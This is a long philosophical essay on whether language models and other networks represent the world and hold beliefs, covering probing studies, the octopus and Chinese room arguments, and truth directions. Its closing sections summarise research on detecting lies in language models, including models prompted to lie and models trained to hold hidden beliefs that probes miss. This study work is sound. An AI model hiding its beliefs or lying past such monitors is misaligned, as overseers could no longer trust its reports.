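The local rules make it harder to decide what counts as an error. Suppose the rule about A4 makes an early layer encode B4 as "yours" when it is "mine", and a later layer corrects it. This looks like a misrepresentation if another part of the network uses the wrong value before the correction. Otherwise, it is more like a figure corrected partway through a calculation.

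The taxi network provides a clearer example. In about a quarter of its illegal turns, the strongest signal was for the wrong intersection. Removing that signal cut the probability of an illegal turn by 55%, and strengthening the signal for the true position cut it by 56%. This is close to the experiment missing for grammar, because the researchers started with the network's own mistakes and corrected them. In another quarter, the true position had the strongest signal, but weaker signals still led to an illegal turn. Those cases are less clearly misrepresentations of the taxi's position.

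The network tends to confuse intersections where the same turns are legal, because their directions in the activations are similar. Most of the time, this does no harm. But the network uses the signal to choose a turn that reaches the destination, not just a legal one, and the right turn can differ between two intersections with the same legal turns. That is a good reason to think that the signal represents a particular intersection, rather than just *a place where you can go north or east*, which would be correct at both. It is also a good reason to think that the network can be wrong about where the taxi is even when its next turn is legal.

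## Whether a model trained only on text can represent the world

The Othello and taxi networks received only lists of moves, but each list came from a small world with fixed rules. Ordinary text is less closely tied to what it describes. People write about things that are absent, imaginary or misremembered, and the word "coconut" does not resemble a coconut. Many researchers therefore doubt that a language model trained only on text could represent anything except text.

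### The octopus and the Chinese room

Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) gives the best-known version of this doubt. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good enough at finding statistical patterns to learn to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

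The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the cable.

The argument behind the story is roughly this:

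1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language, namely what people use the forms to communicate.
2. Text contains only the forms.
3. A system can't learn a relation if its training data contain only one side of it.
4. So a system can't learn meaning from text alone.

The third premise is the most doubtful, because we can often infer a hidden cause from its effects. The Othello network recovered the state of a board from moves alone. Bender and Koller could reply that the network recovered only a pattern, and that researchers could recognise it as a board only because they already knew about the board.

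They also predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away. When they prompted GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for help with the bear, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" The prediction has held up less well than the argument. People have since used models trained only on text to help answer questions about pictures and direct robots. Someone who still accepts the argument has to say that even good answers don't show that a system knows what its words are about.

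In 1980, the philosopher John Searle argued that a system can answer questions in a language without understanding it. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following rules in books. The answers are perfect, but Searle says that nothing in the room understands Chinese. The usual reply is that the person is only part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise all the books and still not understand Chinese.

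Searle distinguished original meaning from derived meaning. A shopping list is about eggs because people write and read it that way, whereas a person's thought can be about eggs without a reader. On his view, a computer's symbols have only derived meaning, as the list does. Bender and Koller similarly say that the octopus's messages make sense only because A interprets them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest the name "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent text, as people see faces in clouds.

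Even if A supplies the meaning of the messages, the octopus's inner states may still have meaning of their own. Showing that they don't would require a theory of what gives inner states their content. On the wider question, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

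### Meaning from relations among concepts

Conceptual role semantics is the view that a state gets its content from its relations to other states, such as the inferences it takes part in. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use it to answer the octopus:

1. The meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts.
2. A model can learn many of these relations from text and reproduce them among its inner states.
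3. So a model trained on text can have states with much of the meaning that human concepts have.

Concepts such as *justice*, *prime number* and *quark* support the first premise, since nobody perceives justice or a quark directly. Piantadosi and Hill add that we can tell whether a model has meanings only by examining how its inner states are related, not by looking at its architecture or training data.

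The main objection is that relations among concepts don't determine what the concepts refer to. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. People there also call it "water" and connect the word with rain and thirst, as we do. The concept has the same role on both planets but refers to different liquids.

Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they deny that reference determines meaning. But then their argument shows only that a model could have a state related to its other states as our concept *coconut* is related to our other concepts, not that the state is about coconuts. There is also a problem about which relations determine meaning. If they all do, your concept of a coconut differs from a model's, or another person's, whenever you disagree about anything connected with coconuts.

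### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Most people who use the name "Peano" never met the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and some know almost nothing about him. They can still refer to him, because they got the name from other people, who got it from others, and so on back to people who knew him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that language models can refer in the same way:

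1. What a name refers to depends on the history of its use in a community, not on each speaker's own contact with the thing.
2. A language model can belong to the community that uses the name "Peano".
3. So when it produces "Peano", the word refers to Peano.

Critics mostly attack the second premise. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that Saul Kripke, who did much to develop this view of names, held that a speaker who borrows a name must *intend* to use it for whatever earlier speakers used it for. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) finds a similar requirement in Putnam. An intention already has content, so if borrowing a name requires one, the argument can't explain how a model first comes to have content.

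Grindrod's *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) avoids this difficulty by separating the meaning of words from the content of mental states. Language depends on a system that existed before any particular speaker, so a model's outputs could be meaningful even if the model has no states with mental content. This seems right, but it shows how little the argument from community can establish. The word "coconut" in a printed phrasebook refers to coconuts, but nobody thinks the phrasebook represents coconuts to itself. Likewise, showing that a model's words refer would not settle what its activations represent.

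### Williams on colours, places and dates

The octopus thought experiment is most persuasive if content can come only from causal contact or from carrying information. A model's state may correlate with the word "coconut", but Williams notes that the word correlates only weakly with coconuts, because people often write about them when none are present. He asks whether structural correspondence could provide content instead, since relations among a model's activations can match relations among things the model has never been in contact with.

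Several studies have found such matches. Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They gave the models prompts containing colour words and compared the activations with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-coordinate system in which similar colours are close together. They tested whether colours that are similar in CIELAB also produce similar activations, and whether a linear map could get from the activations to the colours' positions. The matches were modest but statistically significant. Abdou and colleagues think a perfect match is unlikely, because much besides perception affects how people use colour words.

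Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did something similar with places and dates. They ran names through Llama 2 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and recorded the activation at the end of each name. If the rows of a matrix A are these activations, and Y contains the true dates or the true latitudes and longitudes, their probe is the matrix W that minimises

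‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error, and the second discourages large weights. Such probes could recover dates and locations from the activations, and activity along certain directions followed the order of events in time. (Gurnee and Tegmark trained only the probes, although Williams says they trained the language models on a special dataset.) *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) has since used the same data to look for curved arrangements of dates and places in the smallest of these models.

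Williams gives two ways to explain such a match without saying that the model represents the world. It could be a coincidence, like the match between the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade and the geography of India. Or the model could have inherited it from language. "Turquoise" and "teal" refer to similar colours, and people use them in similar sentences. A model that matches the patterns among colour words will therefore match the colours too, even if only the word patterns matter to how it works.

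To rule out both explanations, we would have to show that the model uses the match between its activations and the world, as a rat may use the links among its place cells. That means showing that the model's processing is sensitive to the relations among its activations, and that its success depends on how well those relations match the world.

There is some evidence that language models are sensitive to relations between their activations. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that, when language models answer questions about capital cities, certain layers add a particular vector to the activation for a country. They extracted the vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it to activations for other countries. The models then tended to answer "Beijing" for "China" and "Mogadishu" for "Somalia". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but when it worked, the answer depended on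 a relation between activations, not just on each activation separately.

### What counts as success for a language model?

Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard yet. A language model still outputs "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people are most likely to write. Williams follows Shea in using the system's history to decide what its task is.

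In the first stage of training, a model predicts the next word in a text, and the training procedure adjusts it according to the probability it gave the actual word. If people usually write something false, training rewards the model for predicting it. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of producing probable text. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and a second network learns to predict their preferences. If people prefer true and helpful answers, the model can acquire the task of giving them. Williams thinks this makes it more likely that the model has states whose function is to match the world.

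But people can only reward what they *believe* to be true. If they haven't heard about Kraków either, they will prefer "Warsaw". Human feedback connects training with the facts through these beliefs, so the connection will be weak wherever people don't check what they believe.

A model that only predicts text might still exploit a match between its internal states and the world. When predicting the name of a country's capital, for example, it could first identify the real capital, then change the answer if the writer seems to know little geography. Shea's theory sets a high standard for this, because the match must directly explain the model's success. A match with geography explains good predictions only if we also assume that people usually write the truth about geography, whereas a match with patterns among words explains them without that assumption. The case that the model represents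 geography would be stronger if it used the same stored facts to predict what both well-informed and badly informed writers would write.

Williams proposes an experiment to decide between the two explanations. Australia's capital is Canberra, but "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney", so the pattern of real capitals differs from the pattern of common word pairs. Researchers could move a layer's activations closer to the first pattern, then separately closer to the second, and see which change improves the model's output more. Improvement means more probable text for a model that has only learned to predict text, and more accurate answers for one trained on human feedback.

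*More than Correlation* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) came close to doing this. The study trained probes for latitude and longitude on two older models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, then pushed the activations for city names towards or away from the positions that matched the real coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming a city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. As Williams observes, both models had learned only to predict text, so on his view the study should have scored them on probability instead of truth. Chen and colleagues also didn't try changing the match with patterns among words, so the inherited match could still explain the result.

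### Do different models converge?

If text-only and image-only models organised things in the same way, that might suggest both had learned how the world is organised. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". One of their reasons is that the more tasks a model must handle, the fewer ways of organising information will work. They admit that models trained on data from different senses may never converge completely, since touch conveys shape but not colour.

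Their main evidence came from pictures on Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model turns each picture into an activation and a language model does the same for each caption. For item *i*, let Nᵃ(i) be the *k* pictures whose activations are most similar to its picture's, and Nᵇ(i) the *k* items whose captions are most similar to its caption. The score for the item is

s(i) = |Nᵃ(i) ∩ Nᵇ(i)| / k

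and the alignment between the models is the average over all items. Suppose *k* is 3 and the item is a pier. If its nearest pictures show a harbour, a bridge and a lighthouse, and its nearest captions describe the harbour, the bridge and a ferry, the score is 2/3. Huh and colleagues found that better language models tended to have higher alignment with vision models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways larger models can score higher on similarity by chance. One affects measures that compare all the similarities among items at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). With *n* items and activations of *d* numbers each, the CKA score for two unrelated models grows roughly with *d/n*, so wider models look more similar. The other comes from searching for the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 possible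 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer went with the right pictures, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. From many shuffles they took a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

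s′ = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ))

A score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3, for example, becomes 0.14. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of models. CKA scores correlated at 0.86 with how good the language model was before the correction, and at only 0.45 afterwards. For the measure based on nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which things are close to which, but not on the overall arrangement or exact distances. They see this as refining the original hypothesis, not refuting it.

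Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours match closely. Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 items, so an item's ten nearest neighbours were often only vaguely like it. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million items instead, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many items to choose from, a vision model might find cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. Agreement held up when the number of neighbours compared was 1% of the collection, but 1% of 15 million is 150,000 items, so the models seem to agree about broad categories but not about the details within them. Better language models had tended to match vision models more closely, but this trend levelled off with recent models.

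This dispute is partly about how much agreement "convergence" requires. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that models agree on some global structure as well as on which items are neighbours, but that they agree less when the test requires distances to match more closely. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange criteria for agreement from weak to strict. They point out that the original hypothesis is that models agree by a strict criterion, but the evidence for it meets only a weak one.

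Even perfect agreement among the models would not settle what they represent, because of the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren argue that such agreement may show only that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They recommend studying how each model uses its activations in a particular task. Williams's experiment also requires this, and it would be necessary even if only one model existed.

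### Models that see and act

Bender and Koller acknowledge that their argument doesn't apply to a model that learns from pictures paired with text. But they think it does apply to a model given a large collection of text and a large collection of photographs with nothing to connect them. They say such a model couldn't answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

Research on convergence makes this less certain. If relations among words match relations among pictures closely enough, a system could work out which words go with which pictures without seeing a pair. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study that matched pictures and words in this way, but say such results come from restricted settings and don't carry over to large, realistic datasets. Their own findings suggest why, since a match limited to broad categories would leave many details unconnected.

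A model trained on photographs has states that depend on coconuts through light and a camera, so it can carry information about coconuts that no one has written down. But this only puts it in the same position as the frog, because we can't determine from more pictures whether a state represents coconuts or round, brown, hairy things.

Training on the results of actions can help with this. Bender and Koller imagine a model that learns the programming language Java from code alone, without seeing what the programs do. They accept that tests included with the code, which pair inputs with expected outputs, could provide partial grounding. A model that writes programs and is rewarded only if they run correctly has a stronger connection with what programs do, because the reward depends on what happens when they run, regardless of what people have written or believe about them. On Shea's theory,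 producing working programs could then be one of the model's tasks, and a state that misrepresents what a command does would make it fail.

A model trained only on text could look up Poland's capital on a website and report what it finds, even though its training never rewarded it for being right about Poland. The website gives the model better information but doesn't change what it was trained to do. A robot's training, by contrast, can depend on what happens in the world, such as whether it picks up a sponge.

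It is less clear whether training of this kind also changes how models organise what they represent. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studies networks that predict how an action will change their surroundings. It notes that most tests of whether different models come to represent things in similar ways have used static material such as pictures and text.

### Does content depend on consciousness?

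According to theories of phenomenal intentionality, original content comes only from conscious experience, so causes, functions and structure can't provide it. Other states have content only by being suitably related to conscious ones. Searle held the similar view that a state has original content only if it could become conscious.

One argument for the view appeals to Swampman's sensation of red. If it can seem to him, rightly or wrongly, that something is red even though he has no history, experience is enough for content. Another argument starts from indeterminacy. The frog's history fits several accounts of what its brain represents, but when you consciously think about a rabbit, it seems obvious that you are thinking about a rabbit and not a collection of rabbit parts. Defenders conclude that experience must supply something that causes and functions don't.

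Critics reply that we would still need to explain how an experience can be about a ball. The view also fits badly with cognitive science, which explains much of perception and movement by representations that nobody is conscious of, such as the eye-position signal. Defenders have to say that these have only borrowed content, or none. Twin Earth is also a problem for the view, because people on the two planets could have exactly the same experience when they drink but think about different liquids. Experience therefore can't determine everything a thought is about.

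If original content requires consciousness, a language model has none unless it is conscious, however well its activations match the world. Chalmers (2023) suggests in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* that models with senses and the ability to act may be better candidates for humanlike consciousness than models that only process text, because human consciousness involves several senses and is closely tied to action.

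But consciousness would not be enough to answer Bender and Koller's argument. The octopus in their story joins the conversation because it is lonely, so it is presumably already conscious, yet the story is meant to persuade us that it still does not know what a coconut is.

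## Whether a language model represents statements as true or false

Even if a language model can represent coconuts, it may not take anything about them to be true. Someone who rejects the sentence "Coconuts grow underground" has to represent its content to do so, so believing something takes more than representing it. Similarly, fearing that Elvis is dead differs from believing it, though the content is the same. A believer takes the content to be true and relies on it in deciding what to say or do. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether the representations that meet his four conditions are beliefs.

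Asking a model whether a statement is true doesn't establish whether the model represents it as true. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that models sometimes answer falsely. A model's answer also need not depend on any internal record of what is true, since training only requires a suitable reply. Many researchers have therefore searched models' activations for a "truth direction", along which true statements lie towards one end and false statements towards the other.

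### Probes for truth

The obvious method is to train a probe on statements that people have labelled as true or false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this in 2023 with 6,084 statements on six topics, such as animals and inventions. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so a probe could not succeed just by learning about one topic. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a model with 33 billion parameters, the probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the topic and the layer.

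People can label only the statements whose truth they already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, because it relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They gave a model each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). A probe turns each activation into a probability p, and its training minimises the average, over all the questions, of

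[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5, because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to 0.

Averaged over five models, probes trained without labels answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with incorrectly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model did not fall, which suggested that the model still encoded the right answers internally even when it gave wrong ones.

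### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann then tested probes like Azaria and Mitchell's on negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half were true. The table gives the probes' accuracy across three late layers.

| Topic | Original statements | Negations | Negations, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

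The probe that scored 37% did worse than chance. Reversing its outputs would have made it right 63% of the time, so it was detecting something, perhaps whether the sentence would be true without the "not". The probes in the last column were trained on the original version of every statement and on labelled negations from the other topic, but they still did only slightly better than chance.

The method without labels did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on simple sentences paired with their negations. Training brought the formula almost to zero, but the probes' accuracy was between 50% and 57%. (Accuracy can't be lower than 50%, because the researcher decides afterwards which of the probe's two classes to call "true".) At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, so it had mostly learned to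 detect negation.

### What people say and what the model accepts

A probe learns to predict labels, and many properties besides truth match the labels on any set of statements that people can label with confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include *true and easily verified online* and *believed by most Westerners*. A probe could be detecting one of these properties instead of truth, just as a response to redness could be mistaken for a response to ripeness in the apples that turn red as they ripen.

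Training a probe without labels doesn't solve this problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula fits any yes-or-no property of the questions equally well. Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms of the formula zero.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" showed experimentally that probes trained without labels can find a feature other than truth. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, was asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so the probes may have found which answer was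 likely to come next.

Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.9 to "Goldfish forget everything after three seconds", a false claim that people often repeat. The probe may be detecting what people commonly say, or it may be detecting what the model treats as true, which would include this myth. Checking the probe's accuracy doesn't help tell these possibilities apart, because the probe is wrong about goldfish either way.

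Researchers could instead write a prompt that mentions the claim and then asks whether a goldfish could learn, over a month, to come when a bell rings. They could then push the activation for the claim towards "false" and ask again.

| | If the probe detects what people say | If it detects what the model treats as true |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's output for the claim | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Can the goldfish learn? | Yes | No |
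| Can it learn, after the push? | Yes | Yes |

The change from "No" to "Yes" in the last column is the most useful evidence. An unchanged "Yes" is harder to interpret, because the model might have accepted the myth without connecting it to what goldfish can learn, as people sometimes do.

### Four standards for belief

A second paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024), proposes four standards for counting a model's internal representation as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Such a representation would mark a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and the model would use it in working out what to write. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

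Accuracy requires the tag to be right about settled matters that the model should know from its training, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. If the tag comes in degrees, researchers can score it with the Brier rule. The penalty is (1 − x)² when a statement is true and x² when it is false, where x is the probability the probe gives to the statement.

Coherence requires the tags on different sentences to fit together. If "Paris is in France" gets 0.9, its negation should get about 0.1, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the tags on those two claims should add up to 1.

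Uniformity requires that the same method of reading whether a model represents a statement as true or false work for every subject. A researcher can test this by training a probe on statements about cities and checking whether it also works on statements about arithmetic.

The use criterion requires the model to rely on its tag for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella. Reliance on this tag is harder to test than the use of grammar, because the effects of changing a belief depend on whether the model is trying to inform or deceive someone. Herrmann and Levinstein don't add Harding's criterion of misrepresentation, since a tag for truth can already misrepresent a sentence by giving it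 the wrong value.

These standards can conflict. In Levinstein and Herrmann's first paper, someone forecasts share prices accurately by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts don't match what the uncle believes, and the uncle invests according to his own predictions. A probe could treat a model in the same way. Where the model is mistaken, a more accurate probe reveals less about what the model relies on.

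Coherence can be misleading too. If a model assigned a probability of 0.6 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation, Burns and colleagues' formula would score a probe better for reporting 0.99 and 0.01 than for reporting the model's actual probabilities. A model could also track truth one way for geography and another way for arithmetic, and use both, yet fail the uniformity test. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. They want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where nobody knows the answer, and they can't if each subject needs its own probe.

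When the standards conflict, the standard of use seems the most important because it connects the tag with the model's own behaviour, but it also has the least evidence.

### Truth directions in newer models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the failures with negation came from the model, not the probes. Using eight Llama models, they trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. A probe passed a topic if it scored true negations higher than false ones more often than not. The probes passed on no topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and all six for the most capable model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This is some evidence that coherence improves with capability, though the standard for passing was low.

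Probes trained on simple statements also worked on trivia questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 55% of the questions correctly. Among the answers that a probe did not class as false, 64% were correct.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, studied four models with two to nine billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" misclassified almost all negated sentences in layers 4 to 10, but classified them well from the middle layers onwards. Early layers don't seem to separate truth from whether a sentence is negative. This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used late layers.

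The best evidence that the model represents truth the same way across subjects is that a probe trained only on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 could separate true from false statements about cities. It scored 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But probes did badly when the statements involved counting. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. So the model did contain the information in a form a probe could read, but along a different direction.

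When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. This result is hard to reconcile with the model attaching a single true-or-false tag to everything it reads, though a person might also judge a sentence only when asked to.

### Changing answers and detecting lies

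Unlike these two studies, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested use in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They asked models whether statements were true, and moved the activations from the "true" side of a direction to the "false" side, or the reverse. This strongly affected the answers. The result is good evidence of use in that one task, but changing a direction that only prepared a model to write the word "True" would have had the same effect. The umbrella test would be stronger, because its answer doesn't contain "true" or "false".

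Lying also separates what a model treats as true from what it is about to write. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, including two activation probes. Prompts led 31 models, ranging from two billion to a trillion parameters, to lie, and all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs, and checked for these beliefs in the models' written reasoning and in their behavior on new tasks. Both probes did much worse on these models. A detector that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up there. One possible explanation for the probes' worse results is that a prompt to lie leaves its own traces in the activations, which a probe can detect without detecting what the model believes.

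Role-play also causes trouble for probes. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested did not reliably identify the falsehoods, especially when the comparison was between right and wrong answers from the same character. Farquhar and colleagues had predicted that it would be hard to distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

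### Does belief need more than an inner direction?

Some critics doubt that any direction in a model's activations could amount to a belief. In 2022 Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model only predicts which words are likely to follow others, so its inner mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth. In his view, a model may contain knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does, and someone who says Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda is speaking figuratively.

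Levinstein and Herrmann reject the argument that language models can't represent the world because their training only rewards prediction, as do Goldstein and Levinstein. Levinstein and Herrmann say the argument confuses a goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit but still needs beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, keeping track of what is true might help a model predict text.

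In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues show one way a language model could come to represent statements as true or false. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, then more slowly learned to separate true statements from false ones. This improved its predictions, presumably because a text with one falsehood is likely to contain another.

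This answers the claim that predicting words rules out tracking truth, but a critic can still argue that belief requires more than tracking. Davidson, for example, held that a state is not a belief unless it fits into a largely coherent system of beliefs. People also revise their beliefs when they get new evidence, and otherwise keep most of them from one day to the next. A direction in one layer does not by itself make a model's states fit together, change with new evidence, or otherwise persist.

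Herrmann and Levinstein can agree, since coherence and use both concern how the tag connects to the rest of the model. They leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time. The models they discuss can learn during a conversation but keep nothing from it afterwards.

### Does belief need an inner direction at all?

On a dispositional account, to believe that it is raining is to be disposed to take an umbrella, to say "yes" if asked whether it is raining, and to be surprised by a dry street. No separate inner state has to represent the rain. Dennett's test for belief is similar, as is the practice in decision theory of inferring people's beliefs from their choices. For example, someone who prefers a bet that pays a dollar if it rains to one that pays a dollar if it snows thinks rain is more likely. A dispositionalist can add that people successfully attributed beliefs to one another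 long before anyone could look inside a brain.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require inner representations. They reply that language models provide poor behavioural evidence about belief but unusually good inner evidence. A model can't spend money, and anything in the prompt may affect its answer, but researchers can read and change all its activations. Part of this reply is now out of date. In 2024 they could say that models did no long-term planning and only produced text, but some models now run programs and use websites, so there is more behaviour to interpret.

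A model's dispositions depend heavily on the prompt. While it plays a conspiracy theorist, it is disposed to defend claims that it would reject in another conversation. A dispositionalist could count only the dispositions that persist across many prompts, though it is unclear how many prompts would be enough. Dispositionalism also has trouble with Blockhead, an imaginary machine with a stored reply to everything. Blockhead would have the right dispositions in conversation, yet most people would deny that it believes anything.

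The evidence that Cooney's 13 models have hidden beliefs came from what the models wrote and did, so a dispositionalist can say that they have the beliefs, whatever the probes find. Someone who thinks belief requires an inner tag has to say either that the probes missed it or that the models don't really have the beliefs. The probes more plausibly missed something, because a model that applies a hidden belief to new tasks must differ internally from one that doesn't, though that difference need not lie along a single direction.
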